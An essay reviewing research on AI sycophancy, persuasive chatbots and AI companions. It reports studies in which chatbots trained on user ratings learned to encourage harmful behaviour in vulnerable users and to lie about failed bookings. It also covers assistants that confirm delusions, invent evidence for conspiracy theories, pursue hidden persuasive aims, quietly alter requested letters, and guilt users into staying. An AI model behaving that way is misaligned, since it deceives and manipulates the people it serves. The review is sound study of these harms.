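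## How does an assistant trained to please come to steer the person it serves?

A feed can only choose among things that other people have made, but an assistant writes its reply for one user, seconds after she has told it what she thinks, so it can agree with her about almost anything. Suppose that before she resigned, the woman who disliked her job had begun to suspect that her manager wanted her gone. She tells the assistant that he left her out of a meeting and asks whether he is pushing her out. It replies that her instinct makes sense. She counts this as a second opinion, and her next prompt assumes that he is trying to get rid of her, which gives the assistant a firmer view to agree with.

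### Where the agreement comes from

Sycophancy comes at least partly from training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases. In 15% of cases, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

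A model that changes its answer isn't always being sycophantic, because the user may have told it something relevant. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate the two by asking how far a model's shift departs from the one that Bayes' rule would recommend. (Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

Companies can also train assistants on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with small language models of the time and simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, a chatbot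 tried to book a trip, but the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. They still rewarded encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible one. If it had treated everyone alike, it would have lost good ratings from one group or the other.

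Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of the trip.

The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does show that training can lead an assistant to single out a few vulnerable people without anyone planning it, and that an average over all users can hide what happens to them.

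### Five agreements

In a numerical example, the woman starts by giving her suspicion a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, so by Bayes' rule each agreement doubles the odds.

| Agreements so far | Her odds | Her confidence | Confidence justified if the assistant always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
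| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 20% |

She does the arithmetic correctly but misjudges the assistant. If it would have agreed whatever the truth was, its agreement is not evidence, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

Most assistants don't agree every time. Suppose an honest adviser would agree with her 80% of the time if the manager wanted her gone and 40% of the time if he didn't. Suppose also that the assistant answers like this adviser in four replies out of ten and agrees automatically in the other six. It will then agree 92% of the time if she is right and 76% of the time if she is wrong, so each agreement should multiply the odds that she is right by only about 1.2. Five agreements would justify 39% confidence. Even that is too high, because it treats the replies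 as independent when they all rest on her own account of her manager.

### What happens to a perfect reasoner

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. Their user has seen some evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis. She tells the assistant, which gives her a new example, d₁, of the kind she would expect if her hypothesis were true. She treats it as a fresh observation of the world. If h is any hypothesis she might hold, then on average

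E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

A large group of such users would therefore be no closer to the truth after talking to the assistant. But each user would become more certain of the hypothesis she happened to mention, because the assistant keeps giving her examples that fit it. This would happen even if she had no bias in favour of her own opinions.

They tested the prediction on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 would feel encouraged but learn nothing, because that sequence fits both rules.

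| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who used the chatbot that praised them didn't have the lowest discovery rate, which suggests the choice of examples mattered more than compliments. But the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was too small to rule out chance, so the main support for the theory comes from how much better people did with random sequences.

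Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a longer conversation. Their user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picking it at random in proportion to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
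2. The bot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a fact at random. A sycophantic reply picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and may make it up.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

The bot has no preferred conclusion. After 100 rounds, some users are nearly certain of the truth and others of the opposite, depending largely on which way they happened to lean early on. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident of the falsehood. An impartial bot almost never caused one. They then tried two remedies. One limited the bot to facts, and the other had the user suspect it of sycophancy and estimate how sycophantic it was.

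| | User assumes the bot is impartial | User suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | More spirals at every level of sycophancy, reaching half of all conversations when every reply is sycophantic | Far fewer, but still more than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Bot may report only true facts | Fewer, but still more than with an impartial bot from 10% upwards | Few, but still more than with an impartial bot from 20% upwards |

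A bot can mislead with true facts by choosing which ones to mention, as in the earlier example of real plane crashes. The suspicious user is safer with a bot that always invents facts to please her than with one that does so half the time, because constant flattery is easy to detect.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. This doesn't quite follow, because a stubborn person who ignores chatbots reasons badly but can't be persuaded by one. The worst results also depend on the user falsely assuming that the bot is impartial. If she has an accurate picture of how it works, probability theory limits how often she can be misled. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she initially considers equally likely, she can become 99% confident of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a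 very small rate would affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

Their user also has no other source of information. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user with two stable states of belief, one accurate and one delusional, and finds that strong enough outside evidence can return her to the accurate one. For the woman, a frank conversation with a colleague might provide that evidence, if she still thought she needed one.

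### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, examines how flattery affects people's judgment. The researchers first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

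In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and others to one that disapproved. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

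Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply, but in only 50% after a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have discouraged apologies partly by drawing attention away from it.

In another of the experiments, some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected them just as much. Labelling a chatbot as AI is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. Such a label is a weaker warning than the one Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user, who knew that the bot might be sycophantic.

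The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right.

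### When the spiral becomes a delusion

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, as Chandra and colleagues recount, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

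*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the complete chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, 391,562 messages in total. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. But the study has no comparison group, and chatbots may be nearly as sycophantic with people who never develop delusions, so we can't conclude from the 80% figure that sycophancy caused these users' delusions.

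A sceptic can also say that the users were becoming ill anyway and the chatbot only supplied the content of their delusions, as radio and television did for earlier patients. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence against this in chat logs from 19 people, many of whom came through the same support group. They built a statistical model that uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. A version in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user.

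A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's earlier messages influenced its own later ones most of all. On average, they nearly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot processes the conversation so far each time it replies, so a claim it made an hour ago is still part of its input. A user who has begun to doubt an idea she gave the chatbot may therefore find it still defending that idea.

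This evidence shows prediction but doesn't prove causation. If a user's condition was worsening for other reasons, the chatbot's messages could predict hers without influencing them. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes most such research for treating the danger as a matter of particular false beliefs. It describes a user who trusts the chatbot more and more until her whole outlook drifts away from the world she shares with other people. Correcting her beliefs one at a time might not reverse this drift.

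### One and a half million conversations

Cases that reach journalists and support groups reveal little about how common the problem is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely tell her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might press her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs always come first. Or her beliefs might be true and her values her own, but she might ask it to draft her public comment and submit something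 that doesn't express her position.

Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this definition. The definition is broad in one respect, since anyone with a false belief is disempowered to some extent, even if the belief came from an honest mistake.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what she understands about her illness, and so could override her wishes, though a good doctor doesn't. Language models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers separately looked for signs that disempowerment had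 occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

| Distortion | What severe potential looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Of value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | None found |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 0.018% |

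Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask about their personal lives.

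The assistant most often distorted reality by endorsing what the user already believed, and seldom by inventing things. In one group of severe cases, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was watching them, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate. Conversations that distorted value judgments or actions were usually steadier. People repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was "toxic", and accepted the assistant's judgment, or they asked for messages to send. For romantic messages, the assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

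Some people who sent such messages came back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is close to the objection that matters in Christman's test, since these users saw how they had come to act and rejected it. But most of the users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret, because they still held them, and people who regretted a message may never have returned to say so. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Counting regret may also overstate harm somewhat, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

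In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, of actual harm to a user's value judgments or actions. A company that trained on these ratings would be rewarding conversations with the potential to distort, and would learn of its mistake only from users who noticed it. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant.

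The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies the model scored highest didn't reduce the share of disempowering replies or raise it much. So this training signal was less harmful than raw user ratings might have been, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

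In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It is tempting to conclude that assistants were taking over people's lives, but Sharma and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- People may have begun to use Claude more for personal matters. This did happen, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.
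- Users may have become more willing to confide in it, which would make existing problems more visible.
- Different people may have been leaving ratings. As models improved, fewer users would have complained about simple failures, so emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample.
- New versions of Claude may have behaved differently. Two came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over several months.

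The data can't separate these explanations. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer of 2025 but fell towards the end of the period. The study didn't follow individuals from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether they came to ask for scripts more often.

### An assistant that holds on to an earlier self

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that gives too much weight to what a user said before, rather than to what she says now, as a sycophantic assistant does. Assistants increasingly keep long conversations and memories of their users, so when someone changes her mind, the assistant may act on an outdated picture of her.

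Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In one version, the executive defended the decision throughout, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In other versions, the executive wavered or reversed in the opposite direction. Across all versions, GPT-5.5 wrote what the executive asked for in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, as it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When the request came without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test complied every time. Some models wrote the requested message but altered its content. Of the 197 emails and announcements, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as added apologies.

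To test how this affects people, Yang gave 360 participants a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup. They worked with an assistant, whose replies Yang had written in advance, on a letter recommending the investment to others. Later a major backer pulled out, and every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

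Forty-five of those 60 participants (75%) sent the suspension letter, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Participants in this group felt no more challenged than those whose assistant had obeyed. When the assistant openly questioned the decision instead, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter sent was a real cancellation.

The other 34 said that suspension was now what they wanted. Yang asked only at the end, so they may have changed their minds before sending the letter, or afterwards to match what they had done. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% of participants drifted back towards suspension. Participants had little personal stake in an imaginary investment, and they couldn't edit the letter directly. The experiment is better evidence that people can miss a substitution than that assistants often make one.

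It also complicates the obvious cure for sycophancy, which is to have assistants push back more. An assistant that resists the woman's resignation letter because she praised her job in March might be protecting her from a passing mood, or holding her to an opinion she has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues found the second problem in systems that serve a user's starting preferences. Yang suggests that what matters is whether the user has given the assistant permission to resist. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn how the system worked. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

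## How far can conversational AI move beliefs and choices?

A sycophantic assistant isn't promoting a particular conclusion, so it mostly pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Researchers have also studied chatbots instructed to argue for a specific conclusion, and some of these shift people's views considerably. But people can change their minds without losing autonomy, and few of the researchers set out to learn whether participants had lost any.

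### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model argued for one side, and the average conversation took nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o moved people's ratings 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

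In these experiments, using information about the participant, such as her existing view and her reasons for it, added only 0.43 points to the AI's persuasive effect on average, though people often fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points.

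The researchers also built a scoring model similar to the preference models that companies use to train assistants, but it predicted belief change instead of approval. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Highly persuasive AI is therefore not limited to companies with the biggest models.

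Supplying information was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models whose only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". Reframing the argument to suit people's moral values was less persuasive than this simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

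Rational persuasion also works by offering evidence, but here accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. The number of claims seems to matter most, and models that make many claims probably get more of them wrong.

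### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including competitive debaters. The persuaders chatted by text with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

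| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage appears to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

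Without those limits, people received two to three claims a minute, far more than anyone could check. They were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think critically. Someone in such a conversation may consider reasons throughout without being able to tell which deserve any weight.

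In a separate experiment, the AI also influenced a choice about real money. People could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7p. Only £1 was at stake, so we can infer little from this about how people would decide whether to resign from a job.

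Most of the persuasion wore off within five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. In the earlier UK experiments, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

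Those chatbots argued fairly openly for their side. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers also told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

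In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Another AI model counted the tactics, which included appeals to fear or guilt and false claims of urgency. More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence, as the table shows.

| Subject | Compared with reading the cards | Effect of adding manipulative tactics |
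|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to agree to sign a petition | No detectable difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake a bonus on their choice | Strengthened more people's existing beliefs, with no other detectable difference |
| Health | The version told to use tactics reversed more beliefs; the version with only a covert goal strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

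In the health studies, the chatbot with a hidden goal did worse than a stack of cards. The cards in these studies looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which may explain the result. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safeguards made it cautious.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and may have backfired, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so the policy finding may not hold everywhere.

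*The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study by researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, tested how GPT-4o influenced people seeking everyday advice. Each of the 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief, such as whether investing more money is generally beneficial even when it is risky. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim that would harm the user in some conversations, a hidden aim meant to help in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. The researchers didn't check whether these changes lasted.

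They called their classification of tactics and incentives PUPPET, and used the conversations to test existing tools for detecting manipulation. Of the tools' nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Language models that read the whole conversation and predicted the participant's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the best of them was still wrong by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points up or down, so predicting that nobody would change would have done almost as well.

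A manipulation detector that fails to predict belief change can still be useful. If it flags a conversation that changed nobody's mind, it may have correctly identified a process harm.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss the subject on which the researchers hoped to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at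 the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a proposed $1,500 monthly payment to everyone by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, although there was a slight effect on an index of three questions (0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for the open conversation).

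One reason is that the assistant seldom had an opening. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. When it did, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But limited exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

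The gap between 1 point and 21 is also partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert messages were already days or weeks old when participants answered the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months.

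People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might have more influence but would also be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies.

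That is a reasonable conclusion about politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots, but it is less reassuring about personal advice. The woman who dislikes her job raises the subject herself for months, so an assistant instructed to keep her there would have a chance to influence her almost every time. Another part of the same study suggests that an assistant can shift attitudes when the subject does come up. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that quietly favoured it, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of this remained three weeks later.

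### What a change of belief shows about autonomy

Some of the largest changes in these experiments may be the least worrying. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people explain a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), more than a quarter of participants became uncertain about their theory after conversations averaging less than eight and a half minutes.

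Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the change in people's beliefs mainly to the factual content of the replies. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the change occurred even when people thought they were talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

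By these accounts of manipulation and autonomy, most of these people probably lost no autonomy. The method showed them reasons, as Klenk requires. They also seem to have little reason to object, under Christman's test, on learning that the AI had answered their evidence with accurate facts. They may have gained some competence, because they could now weigh evidence they had not known about.

But people who respond to reasons can still be misled by whoever supplies those reasons. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The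 difference between the two effects was small enough that it could have been due to chance. About 27% of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of those against. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and the AI making those arguments as more collaborative.

Two changes in belief of about the same size can have very different causes. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, this time with its normal safeguards, gave the participant invented evidence, and their certainty rose to 99%. Someone who moved just as far the other way after hearing accurate facts about vapour trails would score the same on a measure of persuasion.

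Averages also don't show how the change is spread across people, since many small changes and a few very large ones can produce the same average. In the first experiment, arguing against the theories moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for them moved 7% that far. The spread matters because, if the influence was manipulative, the people who changed most would usually have the strongest complaint.

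GPT-4o became less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it was told to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in them by 4.6 points, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Some of its remaining persuasive effect came from true facts presented selectively or without context, so checking each claim would catch much of the deception but not all.

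After the first experiment, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the AI had made false claims against the theories, and its effect remained after those claims were corrected. These results come closer to answering Christman's question than before-and-after ratings do, because they show whether a new belief survives when people learn how they came to hold it. The test is still imperfect because the correction also gave people new arguments, so the second conversation may simply have persuaded them again.

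Small effects need the same careful interpretation. If an assistant soothes the woman every evening so that she keeps putting off leaving, ratings of her intention to stay might not change.

By contrast, influencing many voters slightly need not reduce any one voter's autonomy by much. But a 1-point shift could decide a close election, and that outcome would seriously harm the public.

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies or facts, whereas authenticity concerns values. If a chatbot tells someone that a basic income would cost more than she had assumed, and she stops supporting it, she may be applying the same values to new information. If the information is true, she can now vote more in line with those values, but if it is false, the chatbot has led her to vote against them without changing them.

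## Who is in control in a relationship with an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, partner or confidant. It may run on a dedicated app such as Replika or on a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Users often write the character themselves, choosing its name, its temperament and how it should treat them. Few other users give an AI more detailed instructions about how to influence them. One woman in China modelled a companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote in its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be its girlfriend, it said no, and she felt that the man had turned her down again.

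She was one of 30 people interviewed about their romances with chatbots for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, a study published in March 2026. The researchers recruited participants, mostly young women, through a Chinese social media platform and recorded more than 62 hours of interviews. The relationships had lasted from one month to almost five years.

### From director to partner

Many participants began firmly in control of their companions. One compared herself to a film director working with an actor, and rewrote or regenerated any reply that strayed from her story. Another started with strict prompts but grew uncomfortable with them as the bond deepened, and eventually stopped using them because "even giving him a prompt felt like bullying him". Six participants emptied their companions' prompts, hoping to treat them as independent partners.

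The companion of the woman who felt like a bully later wrote to her that "the autonomy has always been with me because you cannot truly leave me". Possessive lines are common in romantic fiction, and a language model can produce one whether or not it is true. Participants' accounts of their own behaviour are better evidence of who is in control. One man felt that abandoning his companion would be irresponsible. A woman said hers demanded commitments, she often found herself apologising to it, and she felt she was losing her sense of agency.

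*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) offers an explanation from attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies close bonds. People try to stay near those they are attached to and become distressed when they lose them. The paper argues that companions also make people want to care for them, unlike most other objects of attachment. Even on days when a user doesn't need the companion, she may therefore stay because it seems to need her.

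Deleting a prompt doesn't make a companion independent, however, because its training still shapes its replies. A user who gives up control hands much of it to the company, which can change the companion without asking her. After one update, a participant said she could no longer find her partner in the companion.

The researchers conclude that a companion amplifies the user's existing emotional state, which would explain why some participants grew more confident and others more withdrawn. This conclusion is hard to test with interviews, because almost any outcome can be traced to something in the person's past. The researchers also recruited only people whose relationships were continuing, so they interviewed no one who had found it easy to leave.

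### Who leads the conversation?

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), from ETH Zürich and the University of Bergen, studied control on a smaller scale in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* They built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, about 75 hours in total. Participants didn't know that Day had a goal for each conversation. The researchers then interviewed them and gradually revealed Day's instructions.

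Neither side led the whole time. A participant could set a boundary, give a minimal answer or introduce a new subject, and Day could persist, yield or change the topic. Some people felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings. When it said it was bored and wanted to talk about something else, they thought it was deliberately taking over.

Yun and colleagues distinguish this kind of control from autonomy, which they didn't study. A good interviewer may lead a whole conversation and still leave the other person better able to run her life. The researchers' disclosure of Day's goals is more relevant to autonomy, because Christman's test depends on how someone would react to learning how she was influenced. Some participants felt empowered by what they learned, while others lost their enthusiasm once they saw the "puppet-string". But losing enthusiasm isn't quite the same as objecting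 to the influence, just as someone can be disappointed to learn how a magic trick works without feeling wronged by the magician.

### Trying to say goodbye

The user can always end a chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so companion apps evidently don't have to. The audit couldn't show whether the other companies had planned these replies or their models had learned them from fiction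 and role-play.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit. The participant could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

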